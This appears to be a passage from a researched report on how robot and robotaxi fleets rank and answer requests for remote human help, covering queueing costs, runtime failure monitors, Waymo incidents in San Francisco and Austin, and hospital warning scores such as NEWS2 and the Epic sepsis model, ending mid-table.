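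Limiting the workload might reduce automation bias more than any change to the screen, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. But a limit that keeps operators busy only half of the time would cut the 31 robots to about 15. Part of this reduction would be needed even without automation bias, because operators need some spare time for surges.

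Companies could reserve the slow methods for requests where a wrong plan could injure someone. If operators answered one request in ten before seeing the proposal and checked proposals normally on the others, requests would take 20.7 seconds on average and the fan-out would be 27. This would add little time and provide an independent human judgement on the most dangerous tenth. The approach depends on the software selecting the right tenth, and operators would have little reason to look for a dangerous request among the others.

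## What happens when urgency is misjudged or a robot never asks for help?

An operator who checks every plan carefully can still respond too late, because software determines which requests the operator sees first and which ones nobody sees. It can rank an urgent request low or a harmless one high, or close a request that still needed a person. In a silent failure, the robot sends no request, so the software has nothing to rank or close.

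### What each failure costs

In the earlier queue of a delivery robot, a warehouse arm and a taxi on tram tracks, the best order had a delay cost of 87. Suppose the software scores the taxi's delay at 0.2 units a minute instead of 20. Dividing 0.2 by the taxi's 2 minutes of handling time gives 0.1, compared with 1 for the delivery robot and 0.5 for the arm, so the taxi goes last. The true delay cost is then (1 × 1) + (4 × 9) + (20 × 11) = 257, the same as for first come, first served.

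The total rises in steps as the taxi's score falls. Any score above 2 keeps the taxi first, so even a large error may do no harm. A score between 1 and 2 puts the taxi behind the delivery robot and raises the total to 105. Below 1, the taxi also falls behind the arm, which takes 8 minutes, and the total rises to 257. The size of a scoring error therefore matters less than whether it puts an urgent request behind a slow one.

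The same is true when the software ranks a less urgent request too high. Putting the delivery robot first by mistake adds only 18 units to the total, because helping it takes a minute. If the software overrates the arm a hundredfold, the taxi waits 8 minutes and the total is 243, almost as bad as underrating the taxi. If the operator could look at the arm for 20 seconds and put it back in the queue, the total would be about 95.

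If the software wrongly closes the taxi's request, or the taxi never sends one, the cost has no such limit because nobody is on the way. If someone finds the taxi after an hour and it then needs 2 minutes of help, its cost alone is 20 × 62 = 1,240. A wrongly closed request at least leaves a log entry that someone can review later.

### How the errors arise

A score can be badly wrong even when every sensor works. If the taxi's map lacks the tram line, the software may detect only that an empty car has stopped on a quiet street, for which 0.2 would be a reasonable score. The arm's score could be too high because nobody recorded in the fleet software that the packing line had closed for the day.

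Unfamiliar situations can make urgency scores too high or too low. Software that treats anything unusual as trouble will overrate the urgency of a car that has stopped for a street parade. If the software instead sorts requests into known types, it may mistake smoke from a manhole for fog and underrate the urgency. Overconfident models are more likely to close requests wrongly, because the software has no reason to recheck a result reported with 99.9% confidence.

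Silent failures often occur because the fault also disables the means of reporting it. A car in an underground garage may detect that it is stuck and send a request that never arrives. A film of dirt on a lens may hide a distant pedestrian from both the driving software and a fault check that uses the same images. A second check helps little if it relies on the same camera.

A large power cut could cause several of these problems at once. Dark traffic lights create unfamiliar scenes and long queues, and if mobile masts also lose power, some requests for help never arrive.

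### Why a trusted ranking slows recovery

An unranked list gives operators a reason to read every request before choosing. If the operator spends 10 seconds on each of the three requests, every robot waits another 30 seconds, which adds 12.5 units to the total. But the operator then sees the tram tracks and helps the taxi first, which brings the total to about 100 instead of 257. An operator who trusts the ranking starts at the top and reaches the taxi after 9 minutes. This advantage disappears in long queues, because reading 40 requests would take nearly 7 minutes.

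New arrivals make the problem worse because they can keep moving ahead of a misjudged request on a ranked list. The table shows average waits in the textbook queue described earlier, where requests take one minute on average and the operator always finishes one before starting the next.

| Operator busy | Wait with no ranking | Wait at the top of a ranking | Wait at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
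| 50% of the time | 1 minute | 0.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 80% of the time | 4 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 90% of the time | 9 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 90 minutes |

Hospitals use similar software to sort medical images for doctors. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) used queueing theory in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* to show that the software saves the most time in busy, short-staffed settings. A misranked case also waits longest in those settings.

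Sorting requests into only two classes limits the damage from misjudged urgency. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) models a hospital in which several AI tools examine images, and any image that at least one tool flags goes into the priority class. If an operator is busy 80% of the time, an urgent request that the software fails to flag waits an average of 4.3 minutes when a tenth of all requests are flagged, and 6.7 minutes when half are. Adding detectors to a fleet therefore lengthens the wait for any request they all miss, because more of the other requests get priority.

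There is little direct evidence on how people recover from a bad ranking. In the 2012 experiment with unreliable failure alarms, Chien and colleagues found that people did equally well with a full list and with one alarm at a time. The software's errors in such experiments are failures it doesn't detect, which would be missing from a full list too, so this result doesn't show that a fixed order is harmless. Testing recovery would require putting an urgent request near the bottom of the list and timing how long people take to find it.

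### Monitors that watch a robot's software

A *runtime monitor* tries to detect a robot's failures as they happen, without waiting for the robot to ask for help. Most recent research on these monitors concerns robot arms controlled by a learned *policy*, a program that turns camera images into movements. Such an arm may drop an object and continue moving as if to place it.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes an early monitor called Sentinel, which combines two checks. The robot's policy plans several movements ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. One check, called STAC, samples many possible plans each time, measures how much the overlapping parts differ, and adds up the differences over the attempt. It raises an alarm if the total is higher than the totals from 95% of earlier successful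 attempts.

STAC catches erratic behaviour but can miss a robot that steadily puts an object in the wrong place, because the robot's plans are consistent. To catch such failures, Sentinel also gives a vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable for a robot that has only stalled.

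In simulated tasks where most failures were of the steady kind, STAC alone caught 44% of them and the two checks together caught 93%. When a real robot pushed a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures, after 9.6 seconds on average, and raised one false alarm in ten successful attempts. That result is encouraging, but a monitor with a true detection rate of 74% would also catch all ten failures about one time in twenty.

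Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, also used only successful attempts to train and calibrate their system, FAIL-Detect. It learns what the robot normally observes during a success and scores how unusual each new observation is. Conformal prediction then sets an alarm threshold that changes during the attempt. Balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best of several scoring methods in each setting before averaging. The best-performing score took about 0.04 seconds to compute, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC.

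The weakness of this approach is that unusual attempts don't always fail. When Xu's team gave real robots a crumpled towel or one of a new colour but kept the old thresholds, some methods flagged nearly every attempt, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues argue that many of those successes were slow or jerky enough to deserve an alarm. Even so, a fleet entering a new city would send its operators a flood of alarms in the first week.

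*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that reads the internal activity of a *vision-language-action model*, a policy that also follows written instructions. The monitor is trained on successes and failures from several tasks so that it might recognise failure in new ones. The usual measure is the chance that the monitor scores a failed attempt higher than a successful one, where guessing gives 50%. On new simulated tasks, the better version reached 78%. On a real robot, it reached 87% for tasks it had trained on but only 64% for new ones. The threshold is meant to cap false alarms at a chosen rate, but on new tasks the rate exceeded the cap in three of five test settings.

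### Monitors from 2026

*Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's internal activity to estimate how much of the task is left. The monitor raises an alarm if estimated progress falls too far behind the pace of an average successful attempt. Part of the score is elapsed time, which could make the method look better than it is wherever failed attempts last longer than successful ones.

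The simulated tests compare several monitors on the same attempts. The table shows the share of failures each monitor had caught at different points, with thresholds set so that 5% of successful attempts caused a false alarm. Robometer is a large video model that estimates progress. For this comparison, it was retrained on the test tasks.

| Monitor | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | By the end |
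|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| *SAFE*, version with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| *SAFE*, simpler version | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| Robometer, retrained | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Even the fastest of these monitors had missed most failures by the halfway point. STAC, which had worked well in its original tests, separated failures from successes no better than guessing.

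If 20 of every 1,000 attempts fail, a monitor that catches 72% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successful attempts would give about 14 correct alarms and 49 false ones. Fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct, and it would miss about 6 failures.

Results on real robots were less stable. When a robot poured coffee beans, the progress probe scored 26%, while guessing would score 50%. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans take up little of the image and can result from normal-looking movements, so the policy's internal activity hardly changes. Yet the probe scored 84% on the same task after training only on other tasks. With 20 test attempts per task, neither figure is very reliable.

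Other monitors examine the robot's planned movements. *ActProbe* (2026) relies on how much successive plans disagree and how large the planned movements are. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict the consequences of a movement before the robot makes it. It estimates the resulting scene as a compact list of numbers and calculates the risk of failure from that, which adds about 14 milliseconds to each decision.

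On three real tasks, their balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. Their simulated comparisons also show how hard it is to detect failures both early and accurately. One older method raised its first alarm an average of 16% of the way through failed attempts, but its balanced accuracy was only 53%. Another reached 81% balanced accuracy in a different test, but its first alarm came an average of 81% of the way through, a figure that counts missed failures as 100%.

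These rates can't be carried over to street robots. The experiments use short tasks with a clear end, and the monitors are built to detect signs that the task will fail, so they could miss a taxi that illegally passes a school bus but still completes its trip. Monitors that read the policy's internal activity may also miss what the policy misses, as the coffee bean example suggests.

### Avride's watcher

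Avride, which has hundreds of delivery robots on city pavements, uses a separate vision-language model, called the "VLM-watcher", to look for situations that its robots may not understand (Nefedov, 2026, *Context is king*). This is the company's own account, as Nefedov heads its autonomous delivery business.

1. Every few seconds, a moving robot blurs faces and number plates in its camera images and sends a snapshot to the cloud.
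2. A vision-language model describes the scene and compares it with a written list of unusual or sensitive situations.
3. If the scene matches a critical item on the list, the software alerts a remote operator.
4. The operator opens the live video and checks that the robot is behaving properly.

The robot's own software can recognise a police officer, but it may not distinguish an officer walking home from one guarding a crime scene. It might also mistake wet cement for ordinary pavement. In either case the robot detects no problem, so it wouldn't ask for help. The watcher can catch such a failure and request help for the robot. Because the watcher is a different and larger model, it probably makes different mistakes from the robot's software.

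The watcher still has gaps. According to Avride, the robots travel at 5 to 8 km/h, so with a snapshot every 5 seconds, a robot moves 7 to 11 metres between images. It could roll into the cement before the model receives a picture of it, and the model and the operator then need time to respond. The watcher also relies on the robot's own cameras, checks only for what the written list describes, and stops working when the connection drops.

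Nefedov says the system was very accurate when Avride used it to find rare scenes for training data, but gives no figures for missed situations or false alarms. Missing a scene does little harm when collecting training data, so success there is weak evidence of safety. False alarms would also have to be extremely rare. Two hundred robots sending a snapshot every 5 seconds produce 144,000 an hour, so one false alert per 10,000 snapshots would mean about 14 an hour.

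### Scores that rise with waiting time

Raising a request's score while it waits doesn't always help a misjudged request. In the three-robot queue, adding the same amount to every score each minute leaves the order unchanged, so the taxi stays last and the cost is still 257.

Raising a request's score as it waits helps it overtake only later arrivals, and slowly. If each score rises by 0.5 a minute, the taxi's request, scored at 0.1, must wait about 20 minutes to outrank a new request scored at 10. A faster rise would move the taxi ahead sooner, but it would also raise every harmless request and return the queue to first come, first served.

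A simpler method is to set a maximum wait. If nobody has opened a request after, say, 3 minutes, the software could send it to a second operator regardless of its score. But when all the operators are busy, many requests will pass the limit together, and someone will have to rank them again. Neither method helps if the software has closed the request or never received one.

### Missed check-ins

An alarm can sound when a robot's regular messages stop, but it is hard to choose how many missed messages to allow first. Suppose 43 cars each send a message every 5 seconds and the network loses 1% of them at random. An alarm at every missed message would produce about 310 false alarms an hour. Waiting for three missed messages in a row would reduce that to about one every 32 hours, and the server would still detect a dead car within 15 seconds. Real networks lose messages in bursts, for instance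 when a car enters a tunnel, so the three-message rule would produce more false alarms in practice.

Check-ins detect a crashed computer or a lost connection but not a robot that is working normally in the wrong place. The taxi on the tram tracks could send a normal check-in every 5 seconds until the tram arrived. Adding the robot's position and planned progress to each check-in would show that it had stopped, but a stopped car may only be waiting for a light. The operator also learns very little about the scene from the alarm, because the robot can no longer send video.

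### Reports from people nearby

Passengers and bystanders can notice a problem without relying on the robot's sensors, software or data connection. Someone at the tram stop can see at once that the taxi is in the way, and a phone number and vehicle ID on the door would let them report it.

The report then needs a quick route to someone who can act, which the cabin crew on Qantas Flight 32 did not have. A fleet could create the same problem by sending calls about blocked tram tracks to the lost property line. Callers may also misread the vehicle ID or exaggerate the danger, so their reports need ranking too. This safeguard fails on an empty street at night, or when the only person nearby is the injured person.

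### Letting operators inspect any robot

Tesla's operators can't connect to a car at will, so an operator who suspects that a car has failed without asking for help can't check its video. A company could instead let operators open any robot's video and protect passengers' privacy by logging who looked and why.

Spot checks are too slow to be the main defence against silent failures. Suppose an operator with 43 cars spends a tenth of each hour on spot checks, at 10 seconds each. That allows 36 checks an hour, so each car is checked about every 72 minutes, and a silent failure lasts 36 minutes on average before the operator sees it. Starting with cars that have been stopped for longer than usual would find some failures sooner, but it would not help find a car that is still moving and doing something dangerous.

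Spot checks are better for measuring how common silent failures are. If operators check 1,000 cars at random moments and find three in trouble that nobody had reported, roughly 0.3% of the fleet is in unreported trouble at any time. The true share could be higher, because operators look through the same cameras as the car and would also miss a person lying underneath it.

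## What has gone wrong when robotaxi fleets asked people for help?

Several of these failures have already happened on public roads. The cases below all involve Waymo, the leading robotaxi service, so they don't show that its rivals do better. Filings, hearings and news reports show fairly well how long people waited and what operators answered, but rarely how the company ranked its requests. Attributing a failure to the ranking is therefore mostly inference.

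### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and police had to direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car that asks an operator to confirm that it can cross a dark junction waits there for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

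| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals fail, and for several hours Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number, and operators take longer to answer |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service and hurries to park or recall its cars |
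| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a company blog post from three days later. The spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. The spike began around sunset, so poor light may have made the cars less certain, although Waymo has not given this as a reason.

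Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes between noon and 11 pm. Only 829 of its cars drove in the affected area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. Many reports wrongly say that more than 1,500 cars stalled. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), for example, describes "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis".

Waymo told the regulator that ordinary congestion or other people's erratic driving caused some of the stops. The number of long waits for an operator at a dark signal was therefore probably lower than 1,593, but Waymo hasn't published it. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have involved no wait that long.

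More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That leaves at most 63 stops in which someone had to collect the car, which fits the 62 retrievals that Waymo later reported to KQED. Waymo had at first refused to release any of these figures. Its representative called them trade secrets at a meeting with the regulator on 9 January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

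### The 53-minute hold

San Francisco officials had trouble reaching Waymo. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing on 2 March 2026 that her staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. KQED identifies that caller as a 911 dispatcher. Waymo has published no call records, but Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, told the hearing that the company took full responsibility for the gaps in communication. A California law now requires companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

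The mayor, by contrast, reached Waymo's executives almost immediately, according to Carroll. A report of a blocked street could therefore get to the company sooner through the mayor's personal contacts than through the emergency hotline.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars blocking streets delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation. In its filing, Waymo declined to speculate about how the outage had affected first responders, but said it knew of two cars that first responders had moved.

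Any sensible ranking would have put those cars first. Bad ranking may have caused the 40-minute delay, but the public record doesn't show whether the cars had sent help requests, where those requests stood in the queue, or whether an operator answered and the car still couldn't move.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor triage may have contributed. If a company sorts and assigns requests badly, he suggests, delays can spiral beyond what a shortage of operators would cause. He also noticed that some of the stuck cars were blocking other Waymos, and a resident told Fortune (2025) that five of them had crowded the junction outside his home. In such a jam, helping the car at the back achieves nothing until the car at the front has moved, so a system that treats every car as independent could easily waste operators'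 time.

### Why requests with one cause should be grouped

During a power cut, hundreds of cars may send operators separate requests about dark signals that all have the same cause. If operators answer them one by one, the cars soon send more. Suppose 300 cars are driving through a blackout, and each reaches a dark signal after 3 minutes of driving and requests confirmation every time. Twenty operators who need 30 seconds per answer can handle 40 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer only every 7.5 minutes. It drives for 3 of those minutes and waits at a junction for the other 4.5, so about 180 of the 300 cars are standing still at any moment.

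Doubling the number of operators to 40 would still leave at least 60 cars stopped. Putting the requests in a better order wouldn't reduce the total either, because each one takes the same amount of time and comes back.

If the software groups the requests, as cockpit systems do with related alerts, one operator can confirm for all 300 cars that the district has lost power. The cars can then cross without asking, and the other operators are free to help a car that is blocking a fire engine.

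Waymo's own changes take this approach. According to its filing, an internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals surge, and staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. The second change looks more valuable because signals had been dark for five hours before the requests surged, so staff could have marked the region well before the alert would have gone off.

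The group answer should cover only what the cars have in common. For example, "the power is out" is true at every junction in the district, but "you may go" is wrong where a police officer is holding traffic back. Each car would still have to judge its own junction and should send a separate request if it detects a person directing traffic.

SFCTA's summary lists other changes Waymo described at the hearing, including more training for hotline staff and a "triage-type" system for prioritising operational issues. This is the closest Waymo has come to publicly discussing how it sets priorities, and it suggests that the earlier arrangements were inadequate. But it is unclear from the summary whether the new system ranks requests from cars, calls from officials or both. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

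The next large test, the fireworks on 4 July 2026, also went badly. Waymo's cars blocked junctions near the San Francisco waterfront afterwards, and some drivers sat behind them for more than three hours. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, which reprints a New York Times report, says that several cars ran out of battery while tow trucks were stuck in the same traffic. Waymo had prepared by sending an employee to the city's emergency centre and restricting where riders could hail a car. Its spokesperson, Sandy Karp, said the problems had several causes and acknowledged that the cars had contributed to the congestion.

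An alert that counts requests about dark signals would not have detected this jam, because the signals were working. Software that looks for many stopped cars in one area, regardless of why each one requested help, could detect both events.

### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo met a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the federal investigators' preliminary report, gives the sequence:

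1. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three other cars then passed the bus.
3. The Waymo sent an operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed.
5. The operator, who worked in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

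Nobody was hurt. The error happened in daylight and clear weather. The operator was in the United States, so this did not involve Waymo's centres in the Philippines, which have drawn much of the criticism.

The NTSB has not published a reason for the wrong answer, so any explanation is a guess. The operator may have misread the video, pressed the wrong button or assumed from the passing cars that the road was open, and automation bias can't be ruled out. The question may also have been confusing because it combined two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Waymo told reporters that it would remain a "committed and collaborative party" to the investigation, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). That headline overstates the NTSB's findings, because the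 agency has not yet determined a cause.

The sequence shows that a human check can make things worse. The car had already stopped, as the law requires, and it drove on after the operator answered "No". Only that answer could do harm, because a "Yes" would have kept the car stopped.

To judge whether such a check is safe, a company should therefore look at what share of the "No" answers are right, which can be far lower than the operators' overall accuracy. Suppose cars ask this question 1,000 times, the signals are active in 950 cases, and operators are right 99.5% of the time. They will correctly answer "No" about 50 times and wrongly answer "No" about 5 times, so roughly one "No" in eleven would send a car past a bus that is loading children.

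The company could require a second operator to agree before the car moves. This would cut wrong releases from 5 per 1,000 questions to about 0.02 if the two operators made mistakes independently, but their mistakes would often coincide because both would be looking at the same video. The car could also stay stopped until its own sensors detect the stop arms folding in, which would add little delay because a school bus usually leaves within a minute or two.

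Waymo's December 2025 recall addressed a different fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, attributes the fault to an August software release that changed how its cars predicted what others would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on because the software wrongly classified them as being in the bus's way. This error could occur without an operator's involvement. Waymo had corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, eight weeks before the operator's "No".

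Waymo cars continued to pass school buses after the correction. *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (Talk1370) reports that the NTSB added an incident from 25 March 2026 to its investigation. On 9 November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall of 2,895 Waymo vehicles had worked, because most of the known incidents happened after it, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026).

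Neither agency has published how many of the later incidents involved an operator's answer. If most did, better driving software alone would not fix the problem. The NTSB's final report may settle this. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would come out in 2027 or early 2028.

### Sleeping riders and emergency calls

Some help requests concern the rider. If a rider doesn't get out at the end of a trip, a remote Waymo worker speaks to them through the car's loudspeakers and checks the cabin cameras. If the rider still doesn't respond, company rules often require the worker to call 911.

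Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, about one every three days. Austin officials said that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* quotes Roger Patterson, a commander with Austin's ambulance service, as saying that only about 3% of the Austin riders had to go to hospital. Patterson objects that the calls tie up crews who may be needed elsewhere. Dispatchers have to treat a call as a possible heart attack whenever the remote worker can't tell whether the rider is breathing.

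These calls have a positive predictive value of about 3%, if a true positive is a rider who needs hospital care. About 32 crews go out unnecessarily for each such rider, so calling is still worthwhile if leaving that rider without help would do more than 32 times as much harm as one wasted trip. That is clearly true for someone whose heart has stopped, and less clear for someone who is very drunk but stable. The published figures don't separate these cases.

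The 3% is also limited to cases that the remote worker couldn't resolve. It excludes riders who woke up when the worker spoke to them, so it doesn't measure how often a sleeping rider is ill.

The city and the company could reduce the burden of the calls without making fewer of them. If cabin cameras showed reliably that a rider was breathing, dispatchers could send a smaller crew. The case for calling also depends on making the call early. One rider in Los Angeles woke to find firefighters opening the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. He was only asleep, but help that arrives after an hour is useless to someone in cardiac arrest.

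The same kind of monitoring has worked well at least once. In December 2025, a Waymo in San Francisco detected unusual activity in the cabin, and the remote worker who checked on the rider found that she was giving birth and called 911. When asked about sleeping riders, Waymo replied in general terms that it had robust systems and trained professionals to support riders when something happens.

### The ambulance at the Austin shooting

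Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman in Austin's nightlife district killed three people and injured 15. A Waymo picking up a passenger nearby tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the street, in front of an ambulance on its way to the scene. The ambulance took another route.

A bystander's video shows a police officer arriving about 30 seconds in and scanning a code on the side of the car to contact Waymo. He got into the car about 30 seconds later and took nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car to a parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*.

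In a statement, Waymo thanked first responders and said it was committed to continuous learning. The ambulance service told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the delay had no significant effect on patient care. Axios quotes Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports, who called blocking an ambulance in such an emergency an "unacceptable operational failure". Both views are reasonable, because the ambulance had another way through that night but might not next time.

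It isn't public whether the car had asked for help before the officer arrived. Ranking requests would help in only one of three possible cases. If the car sent no request, it was a silent failure. If its request was waiting behind others, a better urgency score could have saved time. If an operator had already answered, the problem was the advice or the car's ability to follow it.

The officer reached Waymo quickly, but the San Francisco dispatcher waited 53 minutes. The main difference is probably the number of cars in trouble. A support system that works well for one blocked street can fail when a hundred are blocked, so a company's everyday response times aren't evidence that it is ready for a disaster.

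Federal regulators consider such scenes common enough to plan for. The Star reports that Jonathan Morrison, who heads the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, wrote to driverless car companies in July 2026 about "a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with emergency crews.

### A rider's unanswered call

In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding back to San Francisco in a Waymo when it entered a construction zone on the highway. By Slade's account, which The Star published in August, the car swerved through the cones, sped up to highway speed in the closed lane and wove past a truck and workers while police officers shouted at it to stop. He pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the highway on its own.

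The article doesn't give the length of the wait, and Waymo has released no log of the call. Karp's published reply doesn't address it. She described the company's recent recalls as proactive and said that unusual cases were becoming rarer as the fleet grew.

It's also unknown whether the car had asked for help. Koopman told the newspaper that cars often don't detect that they are in trouble, and that seems true of this one, which sped up in a closed lane. If so, the rider's button was the only alarm. At 100 km/h, a car covers more than 800 metres in 30 seconds, so even a support line that answers promptly by ordinary standards would have been too slow.

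Waymo's filing refers to rider support and remote assistance as separate functions. A rider's call may therefore wait in a different queue from the cars' own requests, perhaps behind questions about fares or lost phones. Software could rank such a call without analyzing what the rider says, because the car's sensors can provide its speed and detect surrounding cones or a nearby siren. Waymo has not disclosed whether it ranks calls this way.

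Waymo later recalled the software that handled freeway construction zones. According to the recall report filed with NHTSA, the remedy improves recognition of these zones, lowers speeds in them, and allows more remote assistance if a car enters one. The published part of the remedy doesn't mention faster answers to riders.

In January, four months before Slade's ride, Waymo had asked the California regulator not to set a standard for how quickly rider support must answer. It argued that staffing and response times may change as fleets grow and cars learn to solve more problems alone, and that nothing indicated that riders generally waited too long. One bad call doesn't refute that general claim, but outsiders can't check it without Waymo's response times, which the company also opposed having to report.

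## What do hospital warning scores and sepsis alerts show?

Robotaxi companies publish very little about how well their software identifies the cars that need help first. Hospital staff also have to decide who needs help first, because a few nurses look after a whole ward and any patient may suddenly get worse. Researchers have tested hospital warning software on hundreds of thousands of patients, and in some studies they also counted deaths, whereas robot experiments mostly measured task scores and reaction times.

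### Points for vital signs

Hospitals across Britain use a points system called the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2). The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, released the original in 2012 and this version in 2017. A nurse takes six routine measurements, and each earns 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points. The table applies the chart in *The NEWS scoring system* (Royal College of Physicians, 2017) to a hypothetical patient two days after an operation.

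| Measurement | Patient | Range for 0 points | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 12–20 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 96% or more | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | None | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 111–219 | 1 |
| Pulse | 104 | 51–90 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 36.1–38.0 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **6** |

None of these readings is alarming by itself, but the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) requires an urgent response to a total of 5 or 6. The nurse must tell the medical team immediately, request an urgent assessment by someone competent in acute illness, and repeat the measurements at least every hour. If the patient's pulse then rises to 112, the total reaches 7, and the team that comes must include someone with critical care skills.

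A single reading that scores 3 points also triggers action, whatever the total. A patient who is newly confused but otherwise normal has a total of only 3. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires hourly checks and a review by the medical team for that patient, while a patient with the same total from three minor readings may need checks only every 4 to 6 hours. A robot warning score that adds up several signs of trouble would need a similar exception, or operators could miss one very bad sign because the total is low.

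Bryan Williams, who led the score's development, writes in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) that the real challenge was persuading hospitals to replace their own scores with a shared one.

### Models that learn from health records

NEWS2 uses only the latest readings, and a patient who scores 0 may go 12 hours without new ones. A prediction model can recalculate risk automatically, and can also use laboratory results and medical history. Developers fit the model to past patients' records so that it predicts, from earlier data, which patients later got worse. Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, fitted one to 649,418 hospital stays, including 19,153 in which the patient deteriorated. Escobar (2020) writes in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* that such automated scores perform better statistically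 than NEWS.

They are harder to check, though. A nurse can see exactly why the patient above scored 6, but not why a model with dozens of inputs gives someone a high risk score.

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how badly a warning score can perform. Epic Systems sells health record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted its model. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

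In 2021 a team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published a test of the model at the University of Michigan's hospitals. It covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7% of stays. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6.

- The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total.
- It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, which gives a sensitivity of 33%.
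- Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who really had sepsis, was 12%.

Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time. An alert could have helped these patients most, and there was about one of them for every 38 stays with an alert.

### Why the developer's figures were higher

Epic had reported that its sepsis model had a 76% to 83% chance of scoring a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, but the Michigan team found a 63% chance.

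University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons why the tool was less accurate than Epic claimed. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had used different definitions.

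The model's inputs added to the problem because they included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. A high score could therefore partly reflect a doctor's suspicion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 hospital stays by progressively excluding later scores.

| Scores included | Chance of ranking a sepsis patient higher | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
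|---|---|---|---|
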